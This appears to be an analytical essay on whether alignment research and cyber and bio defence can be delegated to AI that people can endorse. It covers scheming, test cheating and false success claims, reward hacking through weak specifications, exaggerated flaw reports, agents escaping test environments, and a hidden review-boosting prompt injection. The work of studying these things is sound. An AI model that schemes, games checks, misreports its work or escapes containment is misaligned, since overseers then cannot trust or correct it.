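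In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. The model produces the text that would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss decides to trust the answer, although it has nothing to do with what the action would cause. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be more subtle than this. Trying again doesn't help, because the client doesn't notice that anything has gone wrong.

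Better interfaces might prevent some mistakes. Wentworth recalls a story about pilots who kept confusing two identical levers until designers put a small rubber wheel on the one for the landing gear. But designers also need expertise to know which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth's main advice is for people to learn more about aligning AI much smarter than themselves, since even partial understanding makes someone a better client.

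In a review below the essay, another writer replied that if people could hardly ever recognise ideas they couldn't have had, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. The reviewer thought cautious people could gain something from delegation by moving one step at a time, but a reckless company might ask its AI for a plan and follow a reckless one.

Wentworth's argument applies more to some people than to others. The researchers who rejected the AI agents' papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had worked on the same questions and could see what was wrong. But nobody has experience of aligning AI far smarter than people, so even experts are partly ignorant clients when they judge research on that problem.

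Yudkowsky is harsher in *AGI Ruin*. He writes that the field has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from noise, and that another billion dollars would mostly produce more noise. He thinks researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. If he is right, the endorsement limit for this kind of research is currently very low. Research by humans alone would have the same weakness, though nobody would be training the researchers to exploit it.

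### Would the AI already be too dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Soares think delegation would fail before anyone had to judge the results. In their view, an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to use. Its developers would need to align it first, which is the problem they wanted it to solve. Part of the reasoning comes from *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky writes that developers can't build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because the same skill covers both. Similarly, an AI that can work out how a future system might deceive its developers can probably work out how to deceive its own.

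In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith discusses a similar claim, which he calls "if science then scheming". Scheming means secretly working against the developers to gain power. The claim is that any AI doing serious science as well as the best humans would scheme by default, perhaps because such work requires long-term goals, or because the AI would start to ask what it really wanted.

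Carlsmith isn't convinced, because a field can have a long-term aim without every AI in it sharing that aim. He mentions process-based supervision and MONA as ways to keep each AI on short tasks. He also doubts that an AI studying, say, the inner workings of another model needs to know much about its own situation. He accepts that alignment research involves unusually dangerous subjects, including human psychology and computer security, but notes that leading models' training data already covers them.

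The view can't be true of all alignment research, because the agents in Anthropic's experiments did useful work without being powerful enough to take over the world. It could still be true of the hardest part, since those agents improved on methods for problems people had already defined, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about ideas nobody has had yet. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* adds that companies are relying on an untried technique to solve a problem they don't expect to solve themselves.

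In reply to this kind of complaint, Carlsmith says that people rarely object when AI does their coding or cancer research. He also argues that building an AI that matches top human alignment researchers can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do that research too. So if humans could build the superintelligence, they could also build the AI researcher and then get its help.

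### Research that experiments can correct

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. In "conceptual research", no experiment or formal proof can settle the question in time, so people have to think and argue. His main examples are philosophy, some political debates and predictions about the distant future.

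Conceptual alignment research, in this sense, includes working out how AI might become dangerous, proposing methods before anyone can test them, and assembling the overall case that a system is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity introduced brilliant new concepts, but it counts as normal science because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating physics and biology, and researchers can run experiments on AI at computer speed. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people in fields like philosophy still disagree after long argument. He hopes developers will automate empirical research first, then use it to run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge everything else. He guesses that they can build an AI equal to top researchers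 without major conceptual advances. He admits that someone would still have to combine the experimental results into an estimate of the danger, which is partly conceptual work.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought that AI companies might find it easier to automate the research that makes AI more powerful than to automate alignment research. Companies can eventually measure how much more powerful AI has become by revenue, or by the world's output of chips and electricity, and they can recover from a failed attempt. To measure progress in alignment they have only fallible human judgement, and they may not recover from a failure.

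An experienced reviewer can usually see that an experiment lacks a control group or that a conclusion goes beyond the data, so her approval teaches an endorsable AI something useful. But when she approves an argument about systems that don't exist yet, the AI mainly learns what she finds convincing.

### Judging the work or trusting the worker

People also evaluate work by asking where it came from. You could check a textbook on string theory by following the physics, or by finding out who wrote and reviewed it. Carlsmith calls the second approach "process-focused" evaluation. It means judging whatever produced the work, whereas process-based supervision means judging each step of the work.

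Most real judgements combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. An AI's explanation of its research has the same problem, because reviewers have learned how much to trust a clear, well-supported argument by reading arguments that people wrote.

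AI can help reviewers, for example by dividing a paper into smaller questions or by debating its weak points. Carlsmith thinks nobody knows how much this will help. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the help of AI debaters. But he is asking only for AI to do research at the level of top human experts, which should be easier to evaluate than research far beyond that level.

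Where reviewers can't judge the work at all, they might study the AI instead. They could train it on easy physics problems, see whether it does well on harder ones they can still check, and use the result to guess how it will do on problems they can't. This fails if the AI is scheming, because it could behave well on every problem people can check.

If overseers approve a step because the AI has usually been right, they aren't judging for themselves whether the step is sensible. Trusting the AI in this way would let it do more, but it would also bring back some of the opaque planning that endorsable AI is meant to avoid.

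### Sound papers, unsound conclusion

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate how likely the next generation is to scheme. Bowkis and his co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents was scheming, because people make systematic errors in judging this kind of work.

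Scientists have often made such errors and recovered. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them to give up the idea. Developers who release a dangerous system thinking it is safe may not be able to recover.

The institute's researchers expect AI's errors to be harder to find than people's, partly because training on approval favours errors that reviewers miss. AI may also make errors that no human would. An agent might put a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. The researchers cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 per cent of the time. These failures are easy to catch because the testers know the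 tasks are impossible.

Even if every paper is sound, people can combine the results badly. Suppose a developer initially sees a 50 per cent chance that a new system is scheming, and ten papers then each report a reassuring test result. Each test always gives a reassuring result if the system is safe, and does so half the time if the system is scheming. If the tests are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

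But suppose all ten tests depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the tests reassure everyone whatever the system is like. (All these figures are invented.) The chance of scheming is then

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.5^{10}+0.2}{\big(0.8\times 0.5^{10}+0.2\big)+1}\approx 17\%$$

A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce the danger. AI could produce those papers easily, and reviewers could reasonably endorse each one. To reduce the danger much further, somebody would have to notice the assumption the papers share and test it in another way.

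Existing methods for helping reviewers don't solve this. In a typical debate method, AI debaters break an argument into steps, and a person judges the disputed one. That works for a chain of logic, where one bad step is enough to reject the conclusion. But a safety estimate depends on how many uncertain pieces of evidence relate to one another, and the debate may never examine those relationships.

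### Winning approval without being right

A system that learns from approval could also become good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

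The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the researchers offered the best of them prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the positions and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

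| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

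People agreed with a position more when an AI argued for it than when a human did, although the position was equally correct either way. Their agreement therefore depended partly on something other than whether the position was right. The AI may have given them better reasons, since it offered far more information, but it would have done so for whichever side the researchers assigned to it. Knowing more about the issue protected people only a little. The AI was more persuasive than humans by 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 points among less-informed ones.

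The participants were members of the public in short conversations, so the results don't show how easily an AI could mislead an alignment researcher who spends weeks reviewing research. They do suggest a partial defence. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 51 words and take about 92 seconds over each, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Overseers could likewise limit the length of an AI's case and take their time over it, and they could also have another AI argue the other side. But even with the limits in the study, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and a short argument can still be wrong.

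### Whose endorsement counts?

The most prominent people in alignment disagree about which methods are sensible, so it isn't obvious whose endorsement should count. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that people in effective altruism have argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano. He says that both are honest humans and people still can't tell who is right. He sees even less hope of settling an argument with an AI that may be lying.

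The disagreement continues. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike, who now leads a team at Anthropic, thinks developers can improve safeguards step by step as their models improve, while Yudkowsky still fears they won't have time. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, nonetheless describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. These people could probably agree on whether a particular experiment was well run, but they disagree about what it implies for much stronger systems.

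The endorsement limit therefore depends on which experts do the endorsing and how they combine their votes. Suppose each of five experts approves 60 per cent of sound proposals and 20 per cent of unsound ones, and their mistakes are independent. (These figures are invented.)

| Approvals required | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 8% | 0.03% |
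| At least three | 68% | 6% |
| At least one | 99% | 67% |

Requiring every expert's approval is very safe but rejects nearly all the good work. Letting any one expert approve a proposal accepts most of the bad work too. Requiring a majority is a compromise between the two, but real experts share many assumptions, and an AI trained to win a majority will learn which experts are easiest to win over. A company could also choose only experts who already like its plans.

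Expert judgement can be useful even when people disagree. Carlsmith points out that biologists continue their work although some people reject evolution. He adds that philosophers often agree on whether an argument is good work while disagreeing about its conclusion. Alignment researchers could similarly ask whether an idea is worth testing, which is easier to agree on than whether it is true. But when a company has to decide whether to release a system, somebody must judge whether the safety argument is true.

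### Testing the judges

Researchers could measure how well people judge such work by planting mistakes for them to find. Carlsmith suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments, finding people who don't notice the flaws, and seeing whether AI assistance helps them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with agents of its own, tries to find them.

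Such tests can give quite precise results. If reviewers found all of 300 planted errors, they would very probably miss less than 1 per cent of errors of that kind, though they might miss much more of other kinds. People tend to plant errors that people can imagine, so it is probably better to have agents plant them. Researchers should also repeat the test after training an AI on the reviewers' approval, because the AI may have learned which errors the reviewers miss.

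Researchers could also test reviewers on problems with known answers. They could give reviewers a recent project whose results weren't in the AI's training data and ask them to choose the best next step using the AI's advice. Or they could check whether non-specialists with AI help reach the same answer as specialists on a question that specialists can answer. These tests would show whether reviewers' approval is a useful guide when they couldn't have done the work themselves.

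Tests that use problems with known answers would probably make people look better at judging research than they are. A problem has a known answer only if somebody found it and others accepted it, so these tests leave out solutions that people would never recognise. Good results would show that reviewers can judge work somewhat beyond their own ability, but not that they can judge work beyond everyone's ability.

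The tests could also help developers decide whose approval should count. Christiano, Yudkowsky and researchers who agree with neither could predict the results of the same unpublished experiments, and developers could give more weight to whoever did best. This would be fairer than choosing judges by reputation. But the experts disagree most about what vastly smarter systems will do, and nobody has results from such systems to test those predictions against.

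## Is endorsable AI enough for defence against attacks?

A defender can promise to use only methods that people endorse, but a criminal, a hostile government or a misaligned AI has no reason to accept the same limit. They will use whatever works, whether or not anyone else can understand it. This would put the defender at a serious disadvantage in some contests, but it hardly matters in those where the defender can remove the attacker's options without outthinking them.

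Suppose a company has an old server that it no longer needs online. If it leaves the server connected and watches for intruders, the result depends on whether the watchers or the intruders are more inventive. If it unplugs the server, someone who can only attack over the internet can't break in, however inventive they are.

The limit therefore hurts a defender most when the two sides keep responding to each other's moves, as in Go. It hurts much less when the defender can act first, when one measure blocks many different attacks, or when everyone already knows what to do but nobody has done it.

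### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Attackers often break into computers through flaws in software. Defenders have to complete five steps to fix a flaw, and users stay exposed if any step fails.

| Step | How people can tell it went well | What mostly holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | The next step confirms it | Insight, though AI now supplies a lot of it |
| Confirm it | An engineer makes the program fail in the way the report describes | Skilled labour |
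| Write a fix | The failure no longer happens and the program's other tests still pass | Labour and some insight |
| Review the fix | The program's maintainers understand the change and accept it | The time of a few people who know the code |
| Install it everywhere | Each computer runs the new version and still does its job | Adoption |

Only the first step regularly needs unusual insight, and people can recognise its result no matter how the AI found it. A tested fix is almost as easy to recognise. Maintainers still have to read the fix, because a hostile AI could repair one flaw and hide another in the same change.

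A simple formula shows why the later steps matter so much. Suppose defenders find a share $f$ of the serious flaws, confirm a share $c$ of those, write fixes for a share $w$ of the confirmed ones, get a share $r$ of the fixes accepted, and see them installed on a share $i$ of the affected computers. Then

$$\text{protection}=f\times c\times w\times r\times i$$

With invented values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, protection is about 10 per cent. An AI that found every flaw would raise protection only to 12 per cent, while getting 90 per cent of fixes accepted would raise it to 29 per cent. The formula treats all flaws as equally useful to an attacker, which is reasonable for ordinary criminals but not for an opponent who can find flaws the defenders missed.

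### What AI has found and fixed

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which asked teams to build AI systems that could find and fix software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026) analyses the contest in detail. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems together found 54 of them (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. The DARPA announcement gave 86 and 68 per cent, which fits a total of 63 planted flaws instead of 70. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. Each successful task cost about $152.

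Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of them first. But the systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches. All 11 patches were for programs written in Java, although six of the flaws were in C. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* notes that a program's maintainers had found and patched one of those six in parallel. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

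In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected defenders early access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It started with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also given vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, because ordinary models were refusing many of their requests.

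The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older model found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity.

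Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed in the original software | 629 |

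Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the reported flaws. That figure doesn't show how many users installed the fixes, and a user may run the old version for years. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of what they checked, but Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without that check.

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, gives a less favourable count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, and about 1,650 marked as duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not security flaws and had not yet assessed nine. Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws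 both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

Anthropic's two records give different numbers of fixes, and VulnCheck suspects carelessness. But by either count, people fixed only a small fraction of what the AI found.

### Why so few flaws get fixed

Anthropic says human checking limits how many flaws it can report. Maintainers are short of time too, and some asked the company to slow down. On average, they took two weeks to patch a serious flaw. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research which found that in 94 per cent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year.

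Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic reported that its business customers used an AI tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It said they were faster because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

Sending a fix with the report probably also helps. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page gives results for 65 open-source projects in which security experts check the AI's findings and test fixes before maintainers see them. The work found 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches. Maintainers accepted 458 patches, equal to 24 per cent of the issues, which is about twice Anthropic's rate. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the companies worked with different projects and counted different things.

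Installing fixes takes even longer. *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an estimate by the security company Tuskira that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a working fix on a company's computers. Companies often spend two to six weeks testing an ordinary patch, for good reason, since a stricter check on a program's input can reject data that used to work. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes outages in November 2026 that may have come from rushed patches, including at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had found.

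A bank that needs 1,000 contractors is short of labour, which AI could supply without using strategies that nobody understands. Endorsable AI could write tests, prepare fixes and check whether an update would break a company's other programs, and engineers would recognise nearly all of this as ordinary good work.

### Could endorsable AI find the flaws itself?

None of these results came from a system limited to endorsable methods, so they don't show that such a system would find as much. But most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard belong to types that programmers have known for decades, such as a program writing outside the memory set aside for it. If a function uses a length supplied by the sender without checking it, a reviewer could recognise that testing it with a wrong length is sensible before seeing the result.

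Skill at finding flaws may lie largely in knowing which of a million lines of code to suspect, and reviewers might not be able to score those hunches well. An endorsable system could make up for weaker hunches by checking more lines, but it would probably still miss some flaws that a system trained on results would find. Those misses would matter little to defenders at present, because they already have tens of thousands of possible flaws still to check.

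Limiting defenders to endorsable AI would be a greater disadvantage if attackers came to rely on unfamiliar types of flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had carried out original security research by themselves, which it hadn't seen before. Defenders could probably still recognise an unfamiliar flaw once someone demonstrated it, but their AI might not be inventive enough to find it before attackers did.

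### How much of a head start do defenders have?

Early access helps only if defenders finish before attackers get similar AI. Let $D$ be the time from finding a flaw to installing the fix, $L$ the time until attackers get a comparable model, and $T$ the time they then need to find and use the flaw. The fix arrives in time if

$$D<L+T$$

AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at cyber tasks. The gap had since narrowed, although AISI warned against using this to predict how quickly open models would match Mythos. A three-to-five-month delay could fit inside a six-month lead, but not if a report first waits months for someone to check it.

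The attackers' abilities are growing quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that in November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The next two models it reported on did substantially better than either trend.

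Publishing a fix can also help attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument that AI agents can work out an attack from public clues about a flaw, so projects need to release fixes faster. *AI finds plenty of security flaws, but almost none of them get exploited* (Joos, 2026) reports that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80.

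Most flaws never lead to a known attack, so the present danger is smaller than the huge backlog suggests. Joos reports that attackers had used 14 (1.3 per cent) of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help and disclosed in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But human attackers have limited time and choose the easiest targets. If AI makes attacks much quicker and easier, attackers may start using flaws that weren't worth the effort before.

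### Defence while an attack is under way

Defenders also have to respond to attackers who get in. In a joint statement, Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told financial firms to consider automated defences that can operate about as fast as AI-driven attacks. No person can approve every step at that speed.

Speed is less of a problem for endorsable AI than it seems. Under MONA, overseers judge steps during training, so the trained system can act without waiting for them. People can also approve a rule in advance, such as disconnecting any computer that suddenly starts copying the whole customer database. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Bank staff would readily endorse stopping such a transfer once they saw the evidence.

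The limit would weaken a defence more against an attacker who kept changing tactics. The best response might be one that overseers would have scored as pointless or harmful, so the system wouldn't have learned it. Nobody knows how often this happens in real networks. The UK government is testing frontier models in its own defences, partly because a model that scores well on an artificial test may not do as well in real use.

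### Known defences against disease

Advanced AI could also help someone cause an epidemic. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for one dangerous laboratory task than the internet alone did. The main defences are early detection, protective equipment, cleaner air and faster vaccines. People have long known the basic idea behind each, but history suggests they have often been slow to use it.

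In 2013, Israeli health workers found poliovirus in sewage and gave extra vaccine to about a million children before the virus had paralysed anyone. Testing sewage for polio was already decades old. A wider system would look for many pathogens in many more places, which mostly takes money, laboratories and people who will act on a warning. AI could help pick out an unfamiliar genetic sequence from the enormous number in a sewage sample, and a biologist could check the result.

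Protective equipment needs even less discovery. Factory workers had used reusable respirators for decades before the COVID-19 pandemic, but many hospitals ran short of masks in early 2020. The US government had used up much of its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and hadn't fully replaced it.

Air cleaning has a similar history. Around 1940, William Wells and his colleagues put ultraviolet lamps in some schools near Philadelphia and saw much less measles in the classrooms that had them. Later trials gave mixed results, and researchers are still studying the safety of newer kinds of lamp. Filters and better ventilation are more established, but most buildings still don't have enough of either to stop an airborne disease from spreading.

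Vaccines are the clearest case where discovery matters. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but only because it could draw on many years of earlier research. Trials and manufacturing then took until December. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A more inventive AI might have improved the design, but it couldn't have made volunteers' immune systems respond faster in the trial or persuaded rich countries to share doses.

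New insight could still produce a vaccine against a whole family of viruses. Doctors wouldn't have to understand how an AI came up with it, because a trial could show whether it was safe and effective. A company training the AI with MONA would need reviewers to see promise in each step towards the vaccine. That is harder, but biologists already make such judgements when they decide which research to fund.

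The attacker's freedom to use strange methods also matters less here. A respirator filters out particles whatever virus they carry, and cleaning the air works against pathogens nobody has seen before. These measures don't cover every way a disease can spread, but where they apply, a pathogen's designer gains little by being clever. They would work much less well if a shortage or public resistance kept people from using them, but secret knowledge would solve neither problem.

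### An AI far beyond its defenders

The hardest attacker to stop would be a misaligned AI much more capable than its human and AI defenders. Several times in 2026, AI agents that companies were testing escaped their test environments and broke into real organisations' computers. A more capable AI might likewise begin its attack from inside the company that built it.

The case against endorsable AI is strong here. Overseers can reward a defence only if they see some reason for it, so their AI learns to guard against attacks that people can imagine or can understand once explained. A vastly superhuman AI could choose an attack outside that range. It might persuade people instead of attacking a computer, since the AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues studied already do better than elite human debaters. If it did attack a computer, it might need only one flaw that the defenders had missed.

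An attack on AISI's hardest simulated network so far gives a mild preview. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra then broke through it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI hadn't deliberately left a way in, and the models found their own routes, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

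There were no human defenders in that test, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it didn't show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Irregular's earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. But these systems are far less capable than the opponent in the argument, and experts who build a network can already be wrong about whether it has a way in.

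The best reply is that defenders may start with a large enough advantage to beat a more skilled attacker. A chess beginner with a king and queen can beat a perfect player who has only a king, because no amount of skill can make up for the missing pieces. If thousands of organisations had fixed common security flaws, disconnected systems that didn't need to be online and kept tested backups, an escaped AI would have fewer computers to take over and fewer ways to earn or steal money. Christiano made a similar point about using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI could exploit.

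Haigh's advice to organisations consists of measures like these, all of which people can endorse today. He acknowledged that none of the advice was new.

But the advantage has to be large. Chess programs have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting a knight down, and nobody knows how much hardening would make up for a given difference in intelligence. The defence also has to be broad, because an escaped AI can ignore the best-protected companies and look for a hospital that still runs twenty-year-old software.

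Defenders can also act before the difference becomes so large. Each generation of AI could help to secure the world against the next, and people could shut down a system that showed signs of hostility while they were still able to. This works only if successive generations are close enough in capability. On AISI's hardest network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A defender preparing for small improvements could have been badly surprised.

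AISI could measure how much stronger an attacker can be before a defence fails. It could give an endorsable AI a month to secure one of these networks, then have it defend the network against a series of stronger models. Success would be good evidence about the next generation or two of models, but much weaker evidence about an AI that surpasses everyone. The more promising defence against such an AI is to prevent anyone from building or releasing it before they can make it safe. People can do that with methods they understand, provided they start while they are still ahead.

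## Can checking a result replace understanding the method?

People can sometimes rely on an answer without knowing how an AI found it, because they can check the answer itself. The strictest check is a formal proof, which a computer tests step by step. If an AI can supply one, overseers don't have to recognise which of the AI's steps were promising, so the limit to methods humans can endorse matters much less. But a formal proof helps only with claims people can state exactly, and they still have to judge whether they stated the right one.

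### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. Its *kernel*, a small program that users have to trust, checks every step of a proof against a short list of logical rules. Larger and less reliable programs can help write the proof, but the kernel rejects it if any step fails.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so let $a=2m$ and $b=2n$. Then

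$$a+b=2m+2n=2(m+n)$$

which is also twice a whole number. The kernel tests the definition of "even", the substitution and the rule for taking out a common factor. If the AI had written $2mn$ at the end, the kernel would have rejected the proof. It makes no difference whether the AI found $m+n$ by algebra or by trying a million random expressions.

A kernel is also much harder to influence than a reviewer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint in which someone hid a tiny instruction asking for a "balanced but ultimately good review", in case a reviewer gave the paper to an AI. Text like that wouldn't sway a kernel, which checks whether each inference follows from a rule.

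A user still has to check that the finished proof contains no skipped steps or unwelcome axioms. Lean's "sorry" keyword lets an author skip a step, and authors can also add axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. The user can also run the proof through a second, independently written kernel in case the first has a bug.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

The same method works for software. A *specification* states precisely what a program must do, and a proof can show that the program meets it for every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

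Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. The obvious specification is that the numbers in the output never decrease, but a program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. The table shows what happens as the company adds conditions.

| Specification | A program that passes | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | (nothing) |
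| In order, and as long as the input | Replace every number with 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, with no number added or lost entirely | Sort, but delete repeats | 1, 3 |
| In order, with each number appearing as often as in the input | Sort | 1, 3, 3 |

Lean would accept a correct proof for any of these programs. If developers used the first specification and rewarded an AI for verified programs, training would favour returning the empty list, because that is easy to prove correct. This is reward hacking through the specification, and a perfect proof checker doesn't prevent it.

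Even the last specification doesn't cover speed. A program could meet it by trying every possible order until it found the right one. For 20 different numbers there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, so at a billion a second this could take 77 years.

A proof can also rest on a wrong description of the computer. In the 1980s, Jon Bentley published a proof that a program for searching a sorted list was correct. In 2006, Joshua Bloch reported that Java's version of the program failed on extremely long lists. The program added two positions in the list to find their midpoint, and the sum could exceed the largest number the program could store. In his proof, Bentley had treated whole numbers as if they had no upper limit.

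### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Full solutions were claimed for 63 per cent of the families and special cases for another 27 per cent. The topics included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science.

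About 42 per cent of the results, or roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is another case of the sorting problem, because a correct proof of a slightly easier statement doesn't solve the original problem.

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*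 (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error.

These numbers are small for such a large collection. thezvi argues that the model must be quite good at checking its own work, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake. But they can find mistakes only in papers they can follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it in the bin.

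Independent confirmation has been slow. At the end of November, Infobae reported that more than half of the proofs still had no Lean verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thought some contained errors, possibly serious ones. An earlier test gives another reason for caution. In February, OpenAI attempted the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge without formalising its answers. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were probably correct, but experts found an error in one OpenAI had been confident about.

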